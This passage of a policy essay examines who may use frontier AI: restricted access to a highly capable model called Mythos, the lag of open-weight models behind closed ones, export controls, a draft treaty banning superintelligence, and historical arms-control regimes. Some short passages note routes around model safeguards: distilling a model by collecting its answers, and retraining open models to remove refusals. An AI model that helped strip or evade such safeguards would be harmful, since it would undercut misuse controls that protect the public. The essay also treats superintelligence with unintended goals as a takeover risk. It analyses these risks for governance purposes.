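Restricting Mythos makes distillation harder because a few vetted users are easier to watch than millions of anonymous ones. Anthropic also keeps most users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. But anyone with a Fable subscription can collect answers from the same underlying model on any subject the safeguards don't block, including general programming, which is useful for finding software flaws.

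The last route is independent development. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so once one of those models matches Mythos, there may be no one controlling who has access. Users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot suspend their accounts.

### A lag of four to seven months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and warned against assuming the same gap for other abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

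This kind of lag is how long ago American models had the scores that the followers have now. It is an average over past models, so it may not predict any particular advance well. A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended between August and November 2026. In November, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months", which suggests that Mythos was harder to match than most models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models in six to twelve months, a period that began in December.

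The restricted users have made some use of the time, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Some of these users reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

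These are counts of flaws found, though, and Anthropic says that confirming, reporting and repairing them is now the slow part. A big software company can send a repair to its customers within days, but hospitals and factories may take months to install it, and some old devices no longer have a maker to write one. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

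The extra months help much less against other dangers. Mythos is also highly capable in biology, and Anthropic vets the life scientists who want its full abilities. Defenders can use the months to make lasting repairs to software, but they cannot immunize people against a pathogen that does not exist yet. The delay also cannot keep these abilities from a government willing to wait half a year.

### Export controls on weights

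In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exemptions for companies from allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models no more powerful than the best open ones, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download the open models. The United States never enforced this control and repealed it with the rest of the rule in November 2026.

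If that control had survived, its scope would have shrunk each time a Chinese company published a better model. The US government faced a similar problem with encryption software in the 1990s.

Some American politicians have therefore considered limits on the Chinese models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and other members of Congress have proposed keeping it out of federal agencies. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, have barred DeepSeek's products from official devices. Such rules can protect a ministry's data, but they don't stop a criminal from using a model file that is already on thousands of computers. A general ban would also deprive American start-ups of cheap models that their foreign competitors could keep using.

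The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes competing with the Chinese models instead. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. This would reduce dependence on China but add to the supply of models that nobody can withdraw after release, so safety would depend heavily on the tests.

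### Misuse prevention or unequal defence

The case for restriction is that defenders need a head start, because they have to fix all the important flaws while an attacker needs to find only one. If both get Mythos on the same day, attackers can strike before the repairs are ready. Safeguards alone are not enough, since Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way around them. Excluded countries also benefit from the repairs, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes its software, users in Lagos and Beijing get the update too.

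That benefit covers only shared software. A Brazilian bank or an Indonesian ministry also runs programs written for it alone, which no partner in California will check. Its defenders would have to find the flaws in those programs with weaker tools, and might face attackers who had obtained stronger ones.

Excluded governments also have to trust the US government, which was among the preview's users. It has long had a procedure for deciding which flaws to report to the software's maker and which to keep for its intelligence agencies. A foreign ministry without access cannot know whether someone has already found a flaw in its network and not reported it. Those with access do not always describe the purpose as protecting everyone. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen called finding vulnerabilities "a clear U.S. advantage" and wanted to maintain it.

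A delay of a few months to repair widely used software is easy to defend, but excluding a defensive agency like ENISA is much harder to justify. ENISA had every reason to report the flaws it found, and Anthropic could have monitored its use. The October programme partly addresses this objection by judging applicants on their work and security. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, and the June order showed that the US government can overrule the company within hours.

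## Proposals for a superintelligence ban led by the United States and China

Restrictions on chips and models limit who may use AI, while American companies go on building more capable systems. Some researchers want governments to stop everyone, including those companies, from building superintelligence. The most detailed plan would put the United States and China jointly in charge. All other countries, home to about four in five of the world's people, would have no vote on its rules. No government has adopted the plan.

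### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control of another dangerous technology, atomic energy, in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would license all other nuclear activity and inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

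The Soviet Union refused Baruch's plan. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons, and American scientists would still have known how to build more. Without a veto, it would also have depended on a Security Council in which the United States could usually find a majority. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, then introducing controls. The commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

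### A council of two

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its developers intend, and they think one with other goals could well cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers solve this problem, which might take decades.

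The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

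These limits are far below what developers now use. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 at least 50 models had exceeded it. The abandoned American control on model weights started at a hundred times the ceiling.

Members would have 120 days to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A hidden cluster of 16 would need about a week to carry out 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so it would be poorly suited to training a banned model. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, and could not publish or teach it.

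An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

This draft gives a veto to each of the two leading AI powers, whereas Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each power to also monitor the other with its own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both powers, but it would have no such duty to other members.

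### What other members may decide, receive and risk

A country that joined without a Council seat could complain about another member, request an inspection, and send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. The Council would hold a review conference every three years and could invite selected members to its debates. A country without a seat could also suggest amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. Amendments would take effect once the Council's members agreed, even if every country without a seat objected. By contrast, amending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty takes a majority of its parties, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it.

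In return, members could keep running existing AI models and could normally expect approval to buy AI chips. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, because both powers would have to consent to each sale after considering whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and access to AI infrastructure as ways to persuade countries to join. But no article requires anyone to share chips, money or models, although the preamble refers to preserving the benefits of AI.

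Members would have to open suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year unless the Council changed that limit. American and Chinese officials could interview members' researchers and place auditors in some of their organisations.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable. The rule is a response to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear plants. It would make leaving much less dangerous to the remaining members. It would also take away most of a dissatisfied government's bargaining power, because the government would have to give up or disable its own hardware to leave.

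### What happens to states that refuse

Article I would reserve for members any chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines to make them.

Members would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell advanced non-AI chips to non-members. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre or newer process, a standard that dates from about 2011 and covers the processors in modern phones and computers. A country that stayed out could therefore need the coalition's permission to import ordinary electronics. It could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries and use finished models, although Scher and colleagues suggest ending both kinds of access if necessary.

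Article XII, "Protective Actions", would let a member sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force if the member had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to. Force is meant to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a member could skip these in an emergency. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not aim at conquest or a change of government. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop. The Council would not have to approve the action first, but would review it afterwards.

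The draft's definitions widen this power by counting unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. A non-member that trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 for its own schools would fall under this presumption. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary, but it would judge this itself before any review.

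Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise could not bind a non-member that came under attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The coalition would therefore need Security Council authorisation or would have to persuade other governments to accept a much broader right of self-defence.

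Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. As with Iran's uranium, inspectors could lose track of any chips that survived the bombing of a data centre.

### Two proposals that would not halt AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, put online in July 2025) also proposes withholding chips, but would let the most advanced AI development continue under supervision. An international agency would set safety standards and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make the best AI chips would refuse to export large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the standards.

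This plan would need few participants at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply. Many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. The plan would also cover far fewer goods than the treaty draft, since the best AI chips are less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

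China would probably be outside Belfield's agency, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States and the risk of espionage. He argues that his plan would still be fairer to China than the existing controls, since it offers a way to get them lifted. He acknowledges that others may see it as an arrogant division between states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. His main answer is that once the agreement exists, states would want to keep buying chips "whether they initially agreed with it or not". That may be a good prediction of how states would act out of self-interest, but it doesn't show that they would consent to the arrangement.

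Belfield also expected smuggling to remain fairly small, which looks less likely given how much has been smuggled into China since then. His proposed agreement would give every non-compliant country a reason to use the dealers who have supplied China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want some of the abilities that make AI dangerous and each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They expect rivals to restrain each other with threats instead. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the rest, the others could steal its secrets, sabotage its training or, in extreme cases, attack its data centres.

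The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from the organisation that Hendrycks directs, describes deterrence as one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards in the models. The United States and China could both support this, since neither wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon. The great powers would meanwhile keep developing AI.

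Smaller countries would also have no formal say in the system of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Article XII at least sets conditions for using force and requires a public explanation, while deterrence by sabotage leaves each government to set its own conditions. But it does not require Washington and Beijing to trust each other enough to share control of a treaty.

### Danger to everyone as a reason to bind everyone

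The argument for a worldwide ban starts from the claim that superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If so, Indonesia's distance from the laboratory would not protect it, and a ban with exceptions fails as soon as someone uses one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped. They therefore think a halt of several decades has to include countries that are not yet close to building superintelligence.

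Some proponents of a ban argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments act against far smaller risks from nuclear power and other industries. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming, but most gave a lower chance, so a government that refused to join a ban could be siding with the majority of the researchers surveyed.

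The strongest answer to the complaint about consent is that people have not consented to superintelligence either. Scher and colleagues expect that, on present trends, a private company will build it, with perhaps one to ten people in control. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, those few people would be risking everyone's life without their consent. A worldwide ban would restrict what governments may do, but it would protect their citizens from a decision made in California or Beijing. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to requiring universal consent also applies here, because that requirement would let a single reckless government put everyone at risk.

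This argument supports a ban much better than it supports a council of only the United States and China. The danger may justify stopping Brazil from building superintelligence, but it does not justify denying Brazil a vote on where the limit lies, which research is too dangerous, or when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on practical grounds, saying that the two countries lead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and fewer members can change the rules faster.

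### Foregone development and entrenched advantage

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI as well as dangerous AI. People could keep using existing models, and the ban would permit work on particular applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But general models would stop improving everywhere, so a country whose languages existing models handle badly might have to wait for an exemption to train a better one. Countries that had hoped to use AI to make up for shortages of doctors, teachers and engineers would lose the most.

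The agreement would require the United States and China to stop their own largest training runs, whereas the nuclear treaty lets its leading members keep the weapons it forbids to others. The United States would give up the most because its companies lead the field.

The United States and China would still keep their other advantages. They already hold most of the world's AI computing power, and members could keep their chips. The Council could limit how many new chips the world produced each year, and could refuse another member the machines to make its own. When the halt ended, the countries with the most data centres, chip factories and experienced researchers would be in the best position to move ahead.

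The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a multi-year record of solving safety problems, but leave the details open. Both Council members would then have to agree to lift them. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, let all its members decide after 25 years whether to renew it.

### Limits that have to fall

A fixed limit on training becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes *N* operations to train today would then take *N* / 3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, and the number of chips needed to train it in a given time would fall by the same factor.

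| Years from the start | Operations for a model that first took 10<sup>24</sup> | H100s that can do the work of the first 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.07 |

After about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), a developer could match a model at the original ceiling with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, an amount anyone may use without permission. Sixteen hidden H100s could do the training in a week. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut both limits to a third every year. The limit on unmonitored chips would fall below one H100 during the third year. By the fifth year it would be about 7% of an H100, within the range of a gaming computer.

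Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They doubt anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

That is why the proposals would restrict research. If nobody improves the methods, the limits can stay where they are. But the research ban would have to work very well. The two training limits differ by a factor of 100, so to keep that gap from closing for 20 years, the coalition would have to hold yearly improvement to about 26%, down from 200% today. To keep it from closing for 30 years, the coalition would have to hold improvement to about 17%. A single discovery could also close much of the gap. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a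 factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a research ban, because a new method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could perhaps monitor. But roughly 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

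A country that joins also consents to limits that may become stricter. The head of the technical body could immediately lower a limit for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and the Council could then make the change permanent. A government might join because its universities could keep their small clusters, then find a few years later that it had to surrender them or leave under the agreement's harsh terms. Fixed limits would avoid this unfairness but make the ban less safe each year.

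### A wider council and shared benefits

Scher and colleagues would allow more Council members, particularly states with great power or special influence over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML's lithography machines, but most African and Latin American countries would not. Each new member would also get a veto, so enlarging the Council could make it harder to respond to new dangers.

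A wider council does not need the veto. Scher and colleagues compare their proposed council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 member states from every region and decides by voting. An AI council could require the consent of both powers and a majority of other members for permanent changes. The technical body could still act quickly under its 30-day emergency power. Washington and Beijing would lose some control, but other governments would have a better reason to accept the limits as their own.

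Sharing benefits could address part of the complaint about lost development. Belfield wants his agency, like the IAEA, both to prevent misuse and to spread the benefits. It would help countries obtain computing power and skills, and it would support joint projects for public purposes. He points to French proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and for a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. At 2025 prices, €500 million would buy fewer than 20,000 H100 chips, even if all of it went on chips rather than buildings or electricity.

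Many governments were disappointed with the nuclear treaty, so a promise of such help would carry little weight unless the agreement made it binding. Benefit sharing would also do little to satisfy a government that mainly objects to having no vote.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about a ban. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In the American name, "super intelligence" has the administration's broad meaning.

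After the Shenzhen summit in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This went somewhat further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. The first includes joint declarations on responsible AI, and the second adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training come only in the third. The promises the United States and China made in 2026 belong to the first two stages, and in November of that year the two governments were quarrelling over Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

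The Trump administration also opposes international control in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A year later Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The draft treaty would require restraints on AI development, an international technical body, and Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept this. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger.

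### What developing countries ask for at the United Nations

Most countries without a seat on the proposed Council have also taken no part in earlier efforts to govern AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none of them.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, which reviews evidence on the risks and benefits of AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose rules, and both cover only non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

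Developing countries have mainly used the UN to ask for more AI. They want computing power, training, money and open-weight models, as well as a fair share of seats. In July 2024 more than 140 states sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI abilities. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund for the same purpose.

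These demands are compatible with a ban on superintelligence, because clinics and schools don't need a system that surpasses humans at everything. But they are hard to reconcile with a treaty that would stop general models from improving and leave two countries in control of chipmaking equipment. The treaty would be particularly awkward for China, which has presented itself at the UN as a supporter of wider access and has complained for years about American chip controls. Under the draft, China would help deny chips to any developing country that refused to join.

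## What made these controls last or fail

The superintelligence ban exists only on paper, and the controls on AI chips and models are at most four years old, so most of the evidence on durability comes from the five older cases. The table compares all nine cases as they stood in December 2026. One column covers supplier unity, and the last covers the other three measures of durability: whether the rules lasted, whether the excluded states went without the technology, and what enforcement cost.

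| Control | Imposed by | Excluded | Consent | Benefits offered | Supplier unity | Ease of substitution | In force | Rules, denial and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 firearms ban | 17 signatories, 12 of them European | Perhaps 100 million people in Africa | None from most; conditional from Menelik | Flintlocks; arms for rulers who joined | Poor; France sold to Ethiopia | Rifles hard to make, easier to buy | 1890–1919 | Rules lasted; denial failed in Ethiopia, did better under colonial rule; costly patrols |
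| CoCom | 7 Western states, later 15 and more | Communist states, over 800 million people | None | Almost none | Good on arms, poor on civilian goods | Slow; copying and smuggling | 1949–1994 | Rules lasted; denial partial; lost sales and quarrels among allies |
| NPT | The superpowers and Britain, later five nuclear powers | 186 states, about 4.5 billion people | Signature | Peaceful technology, neighbours' restraint, a promise to disarm | Strong in the Cold War, weaker now | Hard; a few dozen states could try | Since 1970 | Rules in force; few new nuclear states; cheap against most members |
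| Supplier controls on India and Pakistan | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Now 1.7 billion people | None | None until India's 2008 waiver | Russia and China kept selling | India built, Pakistan smuggled | Since 1975, eased for India in 2008 | Rules weakened; both states have the bomb; moderate cost |
| Enforcement against North Korea and Iran | IAEA, Security Council, United States | About 116 million people | Both joined the NPT | Oil and reactors; sanctions relief | China and Russia often opposed Washington | Slow, with smuggled help | Since 1993 and 2003 | Rules disputed; North Korea has the bomb, Iran has none known; sanctions and war |
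| AI chips for China (unfinished) | United States, then Japan and the Netherlands | 1.4 billion people | None | Occasional licensed sales | Good among governments, poor among firms | Slow; memory and lithography limit output | Since 2022 | Rules change almost yearly; denial partial; lost sales and mineral shortages |
| AI chips for third countries (unfinished) | United States | Five countries, just over 600 million people | Compliance without a vote | Licensed chips | One dominant supplier | Very hard | Since November 2026 | Too early to judge; an earlier rule was a dead letter |
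| Most capable AI models (unfinished) | Anthropic, OpenAI, US government | 1.7 billion people fully, most others partly | None | Repaired software; access for vetted users | Chinese developers stand outside | Probably months | Since April 2026 | Terms change within weeks; denial brief so far; low cost |
| Superintelligence ban (untested) | United States and China, if they agreed | About four in five people | Signature without a vote | Existing models; chips for members | Unknown | Easier as methods improve | Never | Untested |

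The older rules ended or changed mainly because the suppliers' own interests changed. The victors of the First World War replaced the 1890 ban, and CoCom's members dissolved it after the Cold War. CoCom lasted 44 years without its targets' consent, so consent is a poor guide to how long rules remain formally in force.

Excluded states were better at getting the technology than at changing the rules. Those that succeeded usually had an outside source and a government able to use what it bought, and controls worked best where one of these was missing. Menelik had French sellers and an army, and Pakistan had Khan's suppliers and a state willing to pay them for years.

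Consent seems to matter more for how much force enforcement requires. Inspectors visit most NPT members without the threat of force, whereas Britain needed warships to search dhows and the United States has bombed Iran. This may be partly because most NPT members have little interest in the bomb, though.

### Power

The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the 1930s depression partly on the lack of a country able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state creates rules and pays to enforce them because it gains the most from them, and that the rules weaken as its lead shrinks.

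CoCom fits the theory reasonably well. The United States founded it when Western Europe depended on American aid, and the allies became harder to manage as they recovered. But they stayed for decades after the aid ended, which the theory doesn't explain. The AI chip controls are a bigger problem for the theory. The United States dominates the supply of chips about as completely as a country can. That lead gave it the means to enforce controls, but it had no settled wish to do so, and it abandoned its own worldwide rule and licensed a chip it had banned.

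In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) treats the nuclear powers as a buyer and every other state as a seller of its right to build a bomb. A single treaty is easy to negotiate, but it offers every state the same benefits, so some states get more than they needed to sign. Separate deals avoid this but take time and effort. The nuclear powers therefore do best by offering a modest treaty to states that are easy to persuade, adding inducements for harder cases, and excluding and punishing states that demand too much.

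Verdier finds three groups of states in the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly in return for little more than access to nuclear fuel and research. The United States had to offer South Korea and Taiwan protection and also threaten them. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

He then tested the argument on when, if ever, 157 countries ratified. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour joined at a rate 41% lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate by 71%. Richer countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, also took longer to join.

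He argues that unity among suppliers also mattered. From 1977 the Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't meet for thirteen years. The United States, Canada and Australia, which had the uranium, disagreed with European governments whose firms wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. Between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. The timing fits his argument, but superpower relations also deteriorated in those years, and a single variable for the whole period can't separate the two causes.

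Verdier finds that harsher treatment of states outside a treaty brings in members that would rather have stayed out, and that these are the most likely to cheat. The more a coalition relies on threats to recruit, the more it must police its own members. North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at Soviet urging to get reactors, is a good example. The proposed superintelligence treaty would be exposed to the same problem, because its members would deny chips to non-members and might attack their data centres.

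Verdier also gives a reason why the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Their allies gave up the bomb in exchange for protection, and he thinks that protection would lose its credibility if the protectors seriously disarmed. Disarming as India demanded would then have risked Germany or Japan building their own bombs. This argument is plausible against complete disarmament but weak against partial cuts, since neither country responded to the deep cuts since the mid-1980s by building a bomb.

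His model assumes that the nuclear powers act as one, but they no longer do so over Iran and North Korea. Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion partly fills this gap, and *Durable institution under fire* likewise suggests that the treaty's success may have depended on the conditions of its time. Separate deals can also work against a common rule. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warned that putting American talks with Iran ahead of the treaty's own negotiations could produce contradictions and endanger the treaty.

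### Exchange

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave hegemonic stability theory its name and then became its best-known critic. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he argued that cooperation can survive the decline of the state that started it. As Buchanan and Keohane summarise the argument, institutions make deals easier to reach, supply information, and let governments show that they will keep their word. Governments keep cooperating because they would be worse off if they had to start again.

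On this account, a control should last while each participant gets more from it than from leaving. It should fail when one side stops providing what it promised, or when members learn that others are cheating. Kaplow (2014) argues that when a state gives something up in return for similar restraint by others, and can't be sure they are complying, news about how well members comply in general should affect its own compliance.

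Several states accepted controls while they received or expected something in return. The 2015 agreement with Iran fits this pattern closely. Iran kept to its limits while it expected sanctions relief and later abandoned them. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted while fuel oil was arriving. Menelik of Ethiopia accepted controls on private arms buyers in 1906 because his own government kept its supply. The United Arab Emirates gave up Chinese equipment and got American chips.

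Exchange explains why the members of CoCom's embargo stayed together, since each gave up sales on the understanding that the others would too. It explains little about the embargo's targets, the communist states, because they received nothing and were never party to a bargain.

The NPT is the hardest case for the theory because non-nuclear members have stayed even though the nuclear powers have left most of their 1995 promises unfulfilled. The theory could still hold if the benefit that matters to members is their neighbours' restraint, but that doesn't explain why Egypt stays. Kaplow's argument also implies that the missing Iranian uranium should worry Iran's neighbours, since nobody can tell them whether Iran is complying, but none of them has left the treaty so far.

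### Legitimacy

In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the law professor Thomas Franck found it surprising that states obey international law when so little force backs it. He argued that governments comply voluntarily with some rules because they believe the rules were made through a proper process. *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, also by Franck, names four qualities that strengthen this belief: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

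A determinate rule is clear about what it requires. For example, a 1958 convention put the edge of the continental shelf at a depth of 200 metres or as far beyond as anyone could exploit the seabed, which set no real limit. The 1982 law of the sea convention gave distances and a method of measurement, which made it harder for states to excuse breaking the rule. Symbolic validation means the ceremonies and signs that mark a rule as authoritative. Coherence means treating like cases alike, and adherence means the rule follows the accepted rules for making rules.

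The NPT's determinacy is uneven in a way that favours the nuclear powers. The treaty sets an exact date for deciding who counts as a nuclear-weapon state but no date for disarmament. It has also become less coherent since 2008. Tannenwald notes that India and Israel get favourable treatment outside the treaty while Iran gets harsh treatment inside it, which suggests to other governments that staying out has advantages.

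Franck treats consent as part of proper process, but he doesn't think it explains every obligation, because the duty to keep a promise can't itself rest on a promise. He concludes that states accept some ground rules simply by belonging to the community of states. A coalition might try to use this argument against a country that refused to sign an AI treaty. The argument would fit poorly, because a limit on training runs is very different from a ground rule that every state already accepts.

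According to Buchanan and Keohane, a government that sees a regime as legitimate doesn't need to be persuaded or paid each time a rule is inconvenient. Similarly, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to obey one even if she thinks it silly. Hurd argues that a state that complies only out of self-interest will keep checking whether something else would serve it better. He expects legitimacy to take more resources than coercion in the short run and fewer in the long run.

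If this is right, controls should need more enforcement when excluded states think them unfair, and disputes over fairness should weaken support before they cause states to leave. Non-nuclear states' resistance to tougher inspections fits this, as does the contrast between Europe's defiance over the Siberian pipeline and the stricter laws Japan passed after the Toshiba affair. But self-interest could also explain both responses, since Europe wanted the gas and the contracts, and Japan had a large American market to lose.

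Many states have stayed in a treaty they call unfair, which counts against the theory, or at least a simple version of it. In 1968, for example, Mexico's delegate, Alfonso García Robles, compared the draft NPT with the Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons, which didn't discriminate between its members. He called the regional treaty "far superior to the draft before us", according to *The Nuclear Club*, and pressed for changes. Mexico then ratified early. It may have thought the treaty good enough once its objections had been heard, or it may simply have had no use for a bomb.

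The rest of the region was slower to join the NPT. Verdier found that Latin American countries in a defence pact with the United States joined at a rate 57% lower than that of comparable states, and he could not readily explain why. Their own regional treaty, which treated its members equally, can't fully explain the delay, because Argentina, Brazil and Chile, among the last to join the NPT, didn't bring the regional treaty fully into force for themselves until 1994.

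Verdier also found no sign in his main model that states joined faster as membership grew, which counts against the idea that they joined to conform. But this is evidence about peer pressure, not about whether states thought the treaty fair, because a government can think a treaty unfair no matter how many others have signed it.

### A simple model of restraint

All three explanations describe things that enter a government's decision, so a short formula can show how they combine. Suppose an excluded state values a technology at *V*, and acquiring it despite the control would cost *C*. If it goes ahead, it faces a chance *p* of a punishment of size *S*. If it holds back, it receives a benefit *B*. Going ahead is worth *V* − *C* − *pS*, and holding back is worth *B*. The state therefore holds back while

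*B* + *pS* + *C* ≥ *V*.

Similarly, Verdier argues that a state joins the NPT if the treaty's reward, the penalty for staying out and the cost of a weapons programme together outweigh the intensity of its local rivalry.

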